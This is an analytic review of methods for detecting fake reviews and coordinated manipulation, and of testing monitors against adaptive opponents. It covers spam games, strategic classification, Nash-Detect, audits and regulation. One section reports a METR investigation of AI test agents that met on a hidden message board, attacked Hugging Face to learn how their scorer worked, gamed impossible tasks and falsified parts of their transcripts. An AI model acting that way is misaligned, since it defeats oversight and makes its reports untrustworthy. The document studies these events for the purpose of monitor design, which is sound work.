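Frequent itemset mining ignores dates and tends to find small, tight groups, so Dhawan and colleagues built timing into the search. Their detector, DeFrauder, links two products when the same people rated both at around the same time and agreed on each product's rating. It then merges these links into larger groups. DeFrauder scored 17.64% higher than the best earlier method, averaged over four datasets, on NDCG for the first 50 places, a measure that is higher when the worst offenders are ranked at the top. A version that used timing without ratings also found better groups than one that used ratings without timing.

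*Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) links scattered reviewers through several kinds of relation and how these change over time. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) relies on two things that are hard for a campaign to avoid, which are shifting the overall rating and using accounts more than once.

AI-written profiles make these connections more important. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested detectors against fake users created by a language-model agent. The agent invents a personality, writes reviews of ordinary products to match it, and gives top ratings to the products it is promoting. The paper's own detector is a neural network that combines an account's links to products, the text of its reviews and the time between reviews. Its F1 on these profiles was 0.825, compared with 0.716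 for the best text-only detector. Across five kinds of fake profile, removing the timing data lowered F1 from 0.872 to 0.821, and removing the text lowered it to 0.839.

The ordering of the detectors is plausible, but the scores can't all be right as stated. Swarup and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 4.4% and recall of about 83%, with fake users making up 0.5% to 5% of the total. If the false alarm rate means the share of genuine users flagged, F1 would be about 0.6 with 5% fakes and below 0.3 with 1%. The published F1 would require about a fifth of the users to be fake. The simulated operators may also have been unusually easy to spot. Each fake profile could review up to a tenth of the catalog, or 15,200 titles for Amazon's books, while real users averaged nine reviews. The operators also didn't change their timing in response to the detector. The study therefore supports using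 links and dates along with text, but a site couldn't use it to predict how many AI-written profiles it would catch.

### Agents that found a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

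OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had set up inside an internal system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They joined the attack mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

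METR had a copy of the board and transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it could show what attackers did but not how many other agents were using the board. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had accessed the board. METR then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the board's messages.

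The second search resembles the first step of GSRank, with the board in place of a product. The search was easy because the investigators already knew which shared object to look for. Before the board was known, a monitor would have had to pick it out within a system that agents also used for legitimate work. Two agents' shared use of that system is very weak evidence that they are working together, as it would be if two accounts had reviewed the same bestseller.

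The agents' combined activity did give an earlier warning. On July 4, they sent so many requests to the same system that it went down, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI replaced the system on July 6, which wiped the messages agents had left there, and restarted the experiments on July 7. Within about a day, agents were leaving each other messages again. Removing a place where agents leave messages evidently does little if they still have the same reason to look for one.

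METR didn't test what a monitor watching one agent at a time would have caught, but the transcripts suggest that it could have caught a great deal if it read the agents' reasoning. Agents wrote things like "We've found other agents!" and acknowledged that the attack was outside their tasks. This made them much easier to catch individually than the three Amazon reviewers, who each looked normal.

A monitor that saw only one agent's actions would have had more trouble detecting the cooperation. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help others, which looks like clumsiness or failure in a single log. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Each of their logs would show one odd job, and only the messages reveal that the jobs belonged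 to one project. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which is a reason to compare an agent's log with records kept elsewhere.

METR's numbers are approximate because its investigators couldn't read millions of words per agent and had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and described some agents' conduct too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose. The central facts are more reliable than the detailed counts, because investigators could match the board's messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

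### Copies of one model and hired reviewers

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so similar behavior among them is weaker evidence of coordination than it would be among human reviewers. If three strangers praise the same obscure screensaver in the same week, someone probably arranged it, but three copies of a model that take the same strange step may just have had the same idea. For example, the agent that founded the main message board didn't know that others had started a board five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

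The chance calculation comes out very differently for copies. Suppose that 1,000 copies work on similar tasks and that each of three unusual steps occurs to 30% of them independently. The expected number of pairs that take all three steps is

(1,000 × 999 / 2) × (0.3 × 0.3)³ ≈ 364

without any contact at all. Timing is no help if the developer started them all at once, and neither is similar wording. Most of GSRank's indicators would therefore flag copies that never communicated.

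Better evidence is information that an agent could only have gotten from another agent. A developer could put a different random string in each agent's workspace and search the other agents' logs for it. If the strings are long enough, an accidental match is practically impossible. This would catch agents that share files but miss those that share only ideas.

Counting on one member to give the group away is also riskier when the members are copies. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each of 20 people who behave independently, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one. If 20 copies behave identically and the monitor's mistakes depend only on their behavior, the chance stays at 5%. Hired reviewers have to be recruited and paid, and any of them may later talk to a journalist, as the Amazon reviewer in the book scandal did. The agents needed no payment, and METR found that over 90%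 of those already established on the board joined the attack soon after it began, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". But some overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait or posted under another agent's name by mistake.

In other ways a developer is better placed than a review site. It can search all the agents' logs together, cut off a shared channel, and stop every copy at once, whereas a site that bans one hired reviewer still has to find the others. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

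## Testing a monitor against an opponent that responds

Builders usually test a monitor by holding back part of their labeled data, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on the held-back part. This works when future items resemble past ones. When an opponent adapts to the monitor, future items depend on which monitor the site uses, so data collected beforehand can't contain them.

Testing on newer data only partly fixes this. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, sorted four collections of email by date. In one experiment, they drew training messages from the 2,000 oldest emails, tuned their spam filters on the next 2,000, and tested on everything later. That is fairer than a random split because spam changes over the years. But the senders of the later spam were responding to the filters that email providers were running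 at the time, and had never encountered the filter being tested. An adaptive test lets the opponent change its behavior after learning about the monitor being tested.

### A spam filter that expects disguises

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which each side moves once. The filter's owner trains a filter, and the spammer may then alter messages before sending them. The model assigns a cost to each alteration and a gain to each delivered message. The spammer makes the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, or leaves the message unchanged if those changes would cost more than the gain.

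Dalvi and colleagues' main dataset had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter, which summed the evidence from each word, missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each one, the same filter missed all 481, a failure that a test on held-out old messages would not have revealed.

They also built a filter that anticipates the changes. For each email it receives, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

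P(email received | spam) = Σ P(original message | spam)

The sum covers every original that the spammer would send in this form.

| What the spammer may do | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add words, each at the same cost | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, with long words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The right-hand column is a best case for the filter, because its designers knew exactly how the spammer would respond, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knew the other's costs and gains. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the opponent knows the classifier perfectly.

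Taken literally, the formula also makes the filter let through obvious spam that the spammer could easily have disguised. It assumes a rational spammer would never send such a message unaltered, so it gives the message zero probability of being spam. The same logic explains why the anticipating filter flagged fewer legitimate emails. Real sites get messages from lazy senders as well as careful ones, so a builder who trains against clever opponents should also test against crude ones.

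When Dalvi and colleagues had a spammer and a spam filter repeatedly take turns adapting to each other, the filter's performance never settled but alternated between two levels. The filter came to treat words the spammer had been adding as suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again. Björkegren and colleagues likewise found in simulations that regular retraining can converge slowly or not at all.

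### How far to move a threshold

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, made the model more general. A decision maker publishes a classifier, and each person it judges can change their features before being judged. They do so only if the change costs less than they gain by being accepted. For a broad class of costs, the best response is to raise the bar by exactly the amount that people are willing to pay. With one feature, that means

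new threshold = old threshold + gain / cost per unit

Suppose a shopping site trusts reviews from accounts that have spent at least $100. Honest reviewers have spent between $100 and $300, spread evenly, and spammers between $0 and $100, so the rule separates them perfectly. Getting past the rule is worth $40 to a spammer. Each extra dollar of spending costs the spammer only 50 cents on net, because the goods can be resold. Spammers will therefore spend up to 40 / 0.5 = $80 more, and every spammer who starts above $20 gets through. Raising the threshold to $180 stops them all.

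In Hardt's model, honest people respond too. A customer who has spent $120 would buy another $60 of goods to be believed. Real customers mostly would not know or care about the rule, and the higher threshold would flag 40% of them.

| Threshold | Spammers who adapt | Recall | False positive rate if honest customers ignore the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | 100% | 0% |
| $100 | One in ten | 92% | 0% |
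| $100 | All | 20% | 0% |
| $180 | All | 100% | 40% |

If only one spammer in ten adapts, moving the threshold to $180 raises recall by 8 percentage points and the false positive rate by 40. The right threshold depends on how many opponents adapt, which can't be worked out from theory.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that people respond much less precisely than the standard model assumes. Yelp rounds ratings to half stars, so if restaurants bought exactly as many fake reviews as they needed, ratings would pile up just above the rounding points. An earlier study of Yelp ratings found no significant jump there. Restaurants may still cheat, but they don't aim that exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that, among a wide range of assumptions about how people respond, assuming perfect responses leads to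 the thresholds that put the heaviest burden on honest people. If each person instead responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule, the best threshold is less strict.

Besides raising the threshold, a site can check claims and penalize false ones, an option that *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds. This makes faking less worthwhile and lets the site keep using a signal it would otherwise have to discount.

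Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for reviewing places. They used their own judgment to rate how much each change to a post would hurt a spammer, and rated removing a link or phone number as ten times worse than adding words, because spam without contact details is of little use. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and when they deliberately gave it the wrong ratings. Blending the two classifiers often gave a better balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to gaming. However, they simulated the spammers' responses with a model similar to the one used in training.

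For arbitrary cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding a classifier that is merely better than its close neighbors, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP. Builders therefore usually have to test a few candidates and compare them.

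### Choosing between two monitors

Suppose a site has a text monitor and a behavior monitor but can run only one of them on each review. Spammers can be careful about their wording or their behavior, but not both. The table gives the harm the monitor fails to stop, in arbitrary units.

| | Text monitor | Behavior monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Text-careful spam | 8 | 2 |
| Behavior-careful spam | 1 | 6 |

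If nine-tenths of the site's old spam was behavior-careful, a test on old data gives an average harm of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 for the text monitor and 5.6 for the behavior monitor. The site would choose the text monitor. Spammers would then switch to text-careful spam, and the harm would rise to 8. With the behavior monitor, the harm would be at most 6, whichever kind of spam they sent.

The site can do better by choosing at random for each review. If it uses the text monitor with probability p, the expected harm is

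text-careful spam: 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

behavior-careful spam: p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p

Raising p increases the harm from one kind of spam and reduces the harm from the other, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal. They are equal at p = 4/11, where each kind does about 4.2 units of harm. This cuts the site's worst case by 30% without improving either monitor. The site can safely publish the odds, because neither kind of spam does better than the other, but it must keep each draw secret until the spammer has committed to a review.

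Dritsoula (2017) notes that most earlier game models of intrusion detection and security resources also have a single solution in which the defender randomizes. Randomizing helps only if the monitors have different weaknesses. If text-careful spam did 8 units of harm against both monitors, no mixture of the two would reduce the harm below 8.

### Harm passed instead of fakes caught

The game above is scored by harm, while most detectors are designed for high recall, which counts every fake equally. Suppose there are 90 fakes from new accounts that do 1 unit of harm each, and 10 from trusted accounts that do 20 each. A monitor that catches 88 of the 90 and none of the 10 has a recall of 88% but lets through 202 of the 290 units of harm. A monitor that catches all 10 fakes from trusted accounts and only 10 from new accounts has a recall of 20% but lets through 80 units.

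Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector, Nash-Detect, around this difference. They measured harm by what they call the practical effect, an estimate of how much the surviving fakes raise a business's revenue:

practical effect = 0.035 × (change in average rating) + 0.036 × (change in average rating by elite accounts)

The coefficients come from Michael Luca's research on Yelp ratings and restaurant revenue. Elite accounts belong to established reviewers whose opinions have more influence. The data didn't include Yelp's own elite labels, so Dou and colleagues treated accounts with more than ten reviews as elite.

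The researchers removed accounts already labeled as spammers from three sets of Yelp reviews, covering Chicago, New York and a larger group of areas (YelpZip). They then planted fake reviews and ran five existing detectors. GANG and SpEagle start from suspicious behavior and spread that suspicion along the links between accounts and businesses. fBox looks for small sets of suspicious links, FRAUDAR looks for dense blocks of links, and Prior uses unusual behavior alone. The simulated spammer had five strategies. One used a new account for every review, and the other four used established accounts, chosen either at random or to look ordinary to one type of detector.

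In the Chicago data, the spammer was promoting 30 businesses. The table shows the total practical effect after the site removed the 1% of reviews each detector ranked most suspicious.

| Source of the fakes | FRAUDAR | Other four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Established accounts, strategy that did worst | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Established accounts, strategy that did best | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |

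Dou and colleagues also gradually loosened each detector's threshold against a mixture of spamming strategies. For every detector except FRAUDAR, the spam's practical effect fell only slightly as recall rose from 0 to 0.8. They explain that human reviewers have limited capacity, so easy spam from new accounts fills the review queue and produces high recall, while a few fake reviews from elite accounts stay up and cause most of the damage.

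That explanation is reasonable, but the formula probably exaggerates the effect. A total of 4.9 is about 0.163 per business. Fakes from new accounts, which can't change the elite average, produced at most 0.02 of that. To produce the remaining 0.143, elite averages would have to rise by about four stars. That is hardly possible on a five-star scale unless many of the businesses had no elite reviews and the program counted their average as zero. In that case, the first elite fake would raise the average from 0 to 5 and later ones would add nothing. The spammer posted 15 fakes per business, so a detector could remove 14 of them without reducing the part of the effect that comes from elite averages. Anyone who uses the measure should check how it treats businesses with few reviews.

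### How Nash-Detect trains

Nash-Detect gives each of the five detectors a weight, q, and ranks reviews by the weighted sum of their scores. The simulated spammer has a probability, p, for each strategy. Training looks for the weights that make the spammer's best mixture do as little harm as possible:

minimize over q, maximize over p: Σ max(0, practical effect on each business)

The ranking and removal steps don't change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary optimization won't work. Dou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and error, over 50 rounds. In each round:

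1. The spammer draws a strategy for each business and posts fakes.
2. The detector removes the top 1% of reviews in its ranking.
3. The program calculates the practical effect of what remains and divides it among the missed fakes. Only elite fakes get a share of the elite part.
4. The spammer shifts toward the strategies whose surviving fakes did the most harm, and the detector shifts weight so that the costliest misses would rank higher.

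Adding the detectors' scores together differs from choosing one detector at random, as in the two-by-two game. In the Chicago data, two of the strategies had an effect of about 4.9 against all five detectors, so a random choice would have left the worst case at about 4.9. Adding the scores can do better, because a review that several detectors score as slightly suspicious can reach the top 1% even if no single detector would have ranked it there.

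In training, Nash-Detect kept the practical effect below the worst result of any single detector. It still did so when Dou and colleagues spread the fakes over 15 days and mixed in four-star ratings. For the final test, they gave the spammer new accounts but kept the same businesses. On the Chicago and New York datasets, Nash-Detect allowed less harm on average than any single detector or an equal weighting of all five. On YelpZip, FRAUDAR alone did better. Dou and colleagues say this is because more of the test accounts had over 100 reviews, which made the dense blocks easy to find. They recommend training on more varied accounts and businesses.

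In the final test, the spammer chose among the five strategies with equal probability and did not adapt to the detector, so the results show an average over known strategies. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that training also covered only those five, which leaves out machine-written text, for example. *SafeReview* (2026) comes closer to an open-ended opponent. To protect language models that review scientific papers against hidden instructions, it trains the reviewer alongside a model that keeps generating new instructions. That model is still limited to the attacks its own training leads it to find.

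Nash-Detect also doesn't penalize false positives, because it assumes that human moderators will notice and restore honest reviews. People are poor at telling honest reviews from fake ones without other evidence, so a site would need to give moderators account records too. Even with a perfect detector, there can be more fakes than the queue can hold. On YelpZip, the queue held at most about 6,200 reviews, while the spammer had posted 9,000 fakes.

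### Opponents who never appear

Preparing for the worst case has a price, because a monitor that gives up easily faked signals loses whatever accuracy they provided. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't pay it. Their calculation compares an ordinary model, which every attack defeats, with a robust one that handles attacks as well as anything else. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of items that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

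(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which simplifies to z = p × A

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. That allows it to lose at most 0.95 percentage points, and few robust models lose so little.

The most sophisticated opponents also appear to be rare. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using the mathematical attacks researchers study most. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

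The calculation is sound, but its answer depends on two numbers that are hard to know in advance. One is the cost of being fooled. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p)

For k = 20 and the same 1% of attacks, z is about 16 points, so a robust model with 79% accuracy would do just as well. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves borrowed money beyond the reach of the courts.

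The other number is the rate of attacks, which can rise after a site has made its choice. A site that measures the rate before deployment counts spammers who have had no reason to adapt to this monitor, and more of them will adapt if doing so is profitable. Such an increase is more likely for fake reviews, where brokers sell the same service repeatedly, than for a model that nobody profits from fooling.

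The objection is therefore stronger against worst-case training than against worst-case testing. Testing takes some effort but doesn't make the monitor less accurate, and it shows the owner how badly the monitor could fail. After a bad result, a site might reasonably keep its ordinary monitor if it also watches for signs that anyone has found the weakness.

### A procedure for adaptive tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that language model defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks have often failed when the attacks were adapted to them. A test has to specify the opponent as carefully as the monitor, or its result can't be compared with those of other tests.

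1. State what the opponent knows. Raff and colleagues distinguish opponents who know everything about the model, those who know some of it, and those who can only submit items and see the verdicts. Running the test at more than one level shows how much the monitor depends on secrecy. If harm triples when the opponent learns which signals the monitor uses, a leak would be a serious problem.

2. Give the opponent a budget in the same units as its gain. For a review seller, this is money per fake and days per campaign. For an AI agent, it could be computing time or the number of steps it can take before its task fails. The test should also require the opponent to achieve its original goal. A disguised review that no longer persuades anyone isn't a success.

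3. Fix the number of tries and the feedback after each one. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an opponent with 50 tries has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. The same monitor would look excellent in a test that allowed one try. Delayed or missing feedback makes it harder to learn from failures, so the test should match what the opponent would really see.

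4. Measure the harm passed at a fixed false positive rate. The tester first sets the threshold on recent honest items, for instance so that the monitor flags 1% of them, and then lets the opponent respond. Without this step, a monitor can appear to improve simply by flagging more of everything. Recall is worth reporting as well, since a large gap between recall and harm passed means that the monitor is catching the wrong items.

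5. Include opponents who don't adapt, and those from earlier rounds. Dalvi's anticipating filter could let through spam that nobody had bothered to disguise, and in the repeated game, old tricks started working again after the filter had moved on.

6. Repeat the test after every retraining, with an opponent who can respond to the new version. Replaying attacks that beat the old one only shows that the builder has fixed known problems. If the testers find nothing, the result still applies only to that opponent, with that knowledge, budget and number of tries, because someone more skilled may find what they missed.

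## Running a monitor: disclosure, penalties, audits and retraining

After a monitor passes an adaptive test, its owner must still decide what to reveal about it, how quickly to act on its flags, and how to notice when it stops working. These decisions can matter as much as the classifier. For example, Amazon eventually deleted a large share of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought fakes, but the fakes still raised sales.

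### What to publish

Yelp keeps secret how its filter works but lets anyone read the reviews it has filtered out. Most review sites delete suspected fakes without comment, as Google did when *A Tangled Web* (Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith) compared the two policies. A site can also put a warning on the page of a business that keeps attracting fakes.

| Choice | What a spammer learns | What honest users get |
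|---|---|---|
| Publish rules of conduct, such as "no paid reviews" | Nothing about detection | Clear notice of what the site forbids |
| Publish the monitor's signals and thresholds | What to change | Grounds for an appeal |
| Delete silently | Which of their own reviews disappeared | Fewer fakes, but no hint about the business |
| Show the filtered reviews | The verdict on everybody's reviews | A way to judge the business and the filter |
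| Put a warning on the business's page | That the site suspects this business | Advice before they buy |

Keeping a monitor's signals secret helps most when those signals are easy to fake. A site can explain its monitor with less risk if the monitor relies on signals that are hard to change. One example is the classifier that Björkegren and colleagues tested in Kenya, which accounts for how hard each signal is to manipulate.

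Keeping verdicts secret protects a filter less than it seems to, because spammers can look up their own reviews to see whether they were filtered. But Yelp's public list of filtered reviews also shows the verdicts on everyone else's, which gives spammers a large set of training data. Mukherjee and colleagues used it to imitate the filter, and a review broker could do the same. The list also lets outsiders study the filter, which they can barely do on other sites.

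On Google Maps, for example, outsiders can only count published reviews that later disappear. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, across 2.7 million posts, reviews naming a member of staff disappeared at almost the same rate as other reviews (1.01 times), despite a rule about such reviews that Google had introduced in April. Google may not be enforcing the rule, or it may be blocking those reviews before anyone can see them, and a count of disappearances can't distinguish the two.

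In 2014, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues had 554 crowd workers choose restaurants on a site built from real data. The site put suspected fake reviews behind a link for some workers, as Yelp does, and silently removed them for others. Workers who could see the suspected fakes spent longer on the site, looked at more restaurants, and more often chose ones with little history of suspected fraud. In a second experiment, which measured trust with a betting game, people trusted the site more when it displayed the suspected fakes along with a summary score for each restaurant.

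This is decent evidence that users can handle the information. It is weaker evidence that they should trust it, since the experiments didn't test whether people would notice a filter that was often wrong. An honest reviewer is more likely to notice a mistake, but only if the site tells them their review is gone. If the site names the rule of conduct but not the signals, the reviewer has enough information to appeal and a spammer learns little.

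### Deleting fakes too late

He and colleagues measured what happens when a site acts slowly. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 Facebook groups recruiting Amazon reviewers, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. Research assistants picked posts roughly at random between October 2019 and June 2020, identified the products, and noted when each seller started and stopped recruiting. The researchers then tracked reviews and sales ranks for these products and 2,714 competing products.

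Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week and stayed higher for several weeks. But those sales include units bought by the paid reviewers, and many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

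Amazon helped to separate these causes in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 of the products had started recruiting just before or during this purge and gained almost no reviews, so their products can serve as a comparison for the 1,307 whose sellers recruited at other times. Relative to the 74, the other products' sales rank fell by about 31% (a lower rank means more sales), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45%. The 2021 version of the paper puts the fall at 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a fall of 31%, since e^(−0.375) is 0.69.

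The comparison group is small, and the purge coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic, when shopping habits changed abruptly. He and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected all products in a given week, and they found no such gap when they treated the purge as if it had happened four weeks earlier or later. Neither check rules out a shock in mid-March that affected those 74 products differently, though the result fits everything else they observed.

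Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on products for which the researchers hadn't seen any recruiting. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, longer text and more photos than the others, which is what sellers in the groups asked for. He et al. conclude that the deletions were well targeted. That seems likely, but they didn't know which individual reviews were fake, so the 43% isn't the share of fake reviews that Amazon deleted.

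The deletions came late compared with the median recruiting campaign, which lasted six days. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100 days.

The $25 product shows why the delay matters. Its seller pays $19.37 for each fake and makes $8 on each ordinary sale. Suppose each fake brings in one extra sale every ten days while it is visible.

| What the site removes | Extra sales per fake | Seller's profit per fake |
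|---|---|---|
| Every fake, after 53 days | 5.3 | $23.03 |
| Every fake, after 24 days | 2.4 | −$0.17 |
| Every fake, after 10 days | 1.0 | −$11.37 |
| 70% of fakes at once, the rest after 53 days | 1.6 on average | −$6.65 |

The monitor in the first row has perfect recall by the end of the year, but buying fakes is still profitable. Catching 70% of them immediately makes the same campaign lose money. A site should therefore report recall by a deadline, such as the share of fakes removed within a week. It can also give the monitor more time by leaving new reviews out of a product's average until it has checked them, although that slows down honest new sellers.

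The delay also harms buyers. After recruiting stopped, the products' ratings fell below where they had started, and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after it ended.

### Penalties beyond deletion

When a fake review is deleted, the seller loses only what that review would still have earned. A study by He and colleagues found that products kept most of their gains in Amazon's search rankings for at least two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, despite the deletions. The researchers suggest that Amazon could lower those products' rankings. Osborne wants regulators to make platforms go further, with suspensions, bans and warnings to consumers.

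A site needs better evidence to penalize a business than to delete a review. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of honest reviews, a business with 1,000 honest reviews will have about two flagged, and has an 86% chance of at least one. If the errors are independent, about one such business in 900 would have eight or more flagged by chance, so a site could investigate once a business reaches eight. It still shouldn't penalize the business automatically, because a competitor might have posted the fakes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose a trust score that falls with every detected fake, which would give competitors a reason to post fakes wherever posting is cheap. A post by the seller recruiting fake reviewers is much stronger evidence.

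Governments can impose larger penalties. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection, paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, and suppressing negative reviews. The ban includes AI-generated fakes, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

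Enforcement began slowly. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, which Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) describes as the agency's first step in enforcing the rule. By then, according to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a violation in one case, which was mainly about false earnings claims. In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and asked for civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. In November 2026, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that included suppressing negative reviews, according to Newsroom America. But the claims also covered shipping promises and supply chains, and the money is compensation for customers.

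The FTC has also backed away from restricting tools that write reviews. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. Mondaq reports that the FTC later decided its complaint had been legally inadequate and the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

Britain has had a specific ban on fake reviews since April 2025, and sites that publish reviews must take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The firm's *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews* (2026) reports that the CMA started by checking more than 100 publishers of reviews and writing to 54 of them, and that 90% of those made changes. This figure doesn't measure whether the number of fake reviews fell, which is harder to achieve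 than a change in procedure.

In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies. According to Gordons' *Five Companies Under CMA Investigation* (2026), the CMA suspects, among other things, that one-star reviews were missing from Autotrader, that staff at the funeral company Dignity were asked to write praise, and that Pasta Evangelists offered discounts for five-star reviews. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that all five cases were still open in mid-October.

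The US penalty is large, but it would be hard to collect from sellers in China. If each fake counted as one violation, the seller making $23.03 per fake would lose money on average once the chance of paying the full penalty exceeded about 1 in 2,300. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products had sellers in China. The British duty on publishers avoids this problem because it applies to the company running the monitor.

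### Counting removals

Trustpilot's report of November 2026 gives the most recent figures from a large site. In 2025 the company removed 7.8 million fake reviews out of 70 million submitted, compared with 4.5 million removed in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). According to Business Quarter, software made 91% of the removals, more than 200 specialists handle complex cases, and 10,338 businesses had active warnings during the year, 20% more than before.

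A 73% rise in removals could mean more fakes, a better monitor or a lower threshold. The number of removals also doesn't determine recall, the share of fakes that the monitor caught. If all the removals were correct and people submitted 9 million fakes, Trustpilot caught 87% of them, and about 2% of the reviews it let through were fake. If they submitted 15 million, it caught 52%, and nearly 12% of the reviews it let through were fake. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after findings about how authentic and representative its reviews were. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

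Comparing sites by their removal rates is no better, because the rates count different things.

| Site | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 11% | Submitted reviews that the company removed as fake |
| Google Maps, 2026 | 1.95% | New reviews that disappeared within seven days |
| Amazon, products with recruiting sellers, 2019–2020 | 43% | Published reviews that Amazon eventually deleted |

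### Auditing what the monitor passed

To estimate recall, someone has to look for bad items among those the monitor didn't flag. Suppose a monitor checks a million items and flags 20,000, of which 18,000 are bad. Its precision is 90%. Auditors then draw 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged items at random and find 10 bad ones, or 0.5%. That implies

missed items = 980,000 × 10 / 2,000 = 4,900

recall = 18,000 / (18,000 + 4,900) ≈ 79%

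A later audit finds 30 bad items. The estimate of missed items rises to 14,700 and recall falls to 55%, even though the monitor still flags the same number of items with the same precision.

| Bad items found in 2,000 | Estimated recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 67–88% |
| 15 | 71% | 60–81% |
| 30 | 55% | 46–64% |

The first and last intervals don't overlap, so the drop from 79% to 55% is almost certainly real, but a drop to 71% could easily be chance. An audit of this size will reveal a collapse but may miss a slow decline for several rounds. Sampling 8,000 items and finding 40 bad ones would narrow the first interval to about 73–84%.

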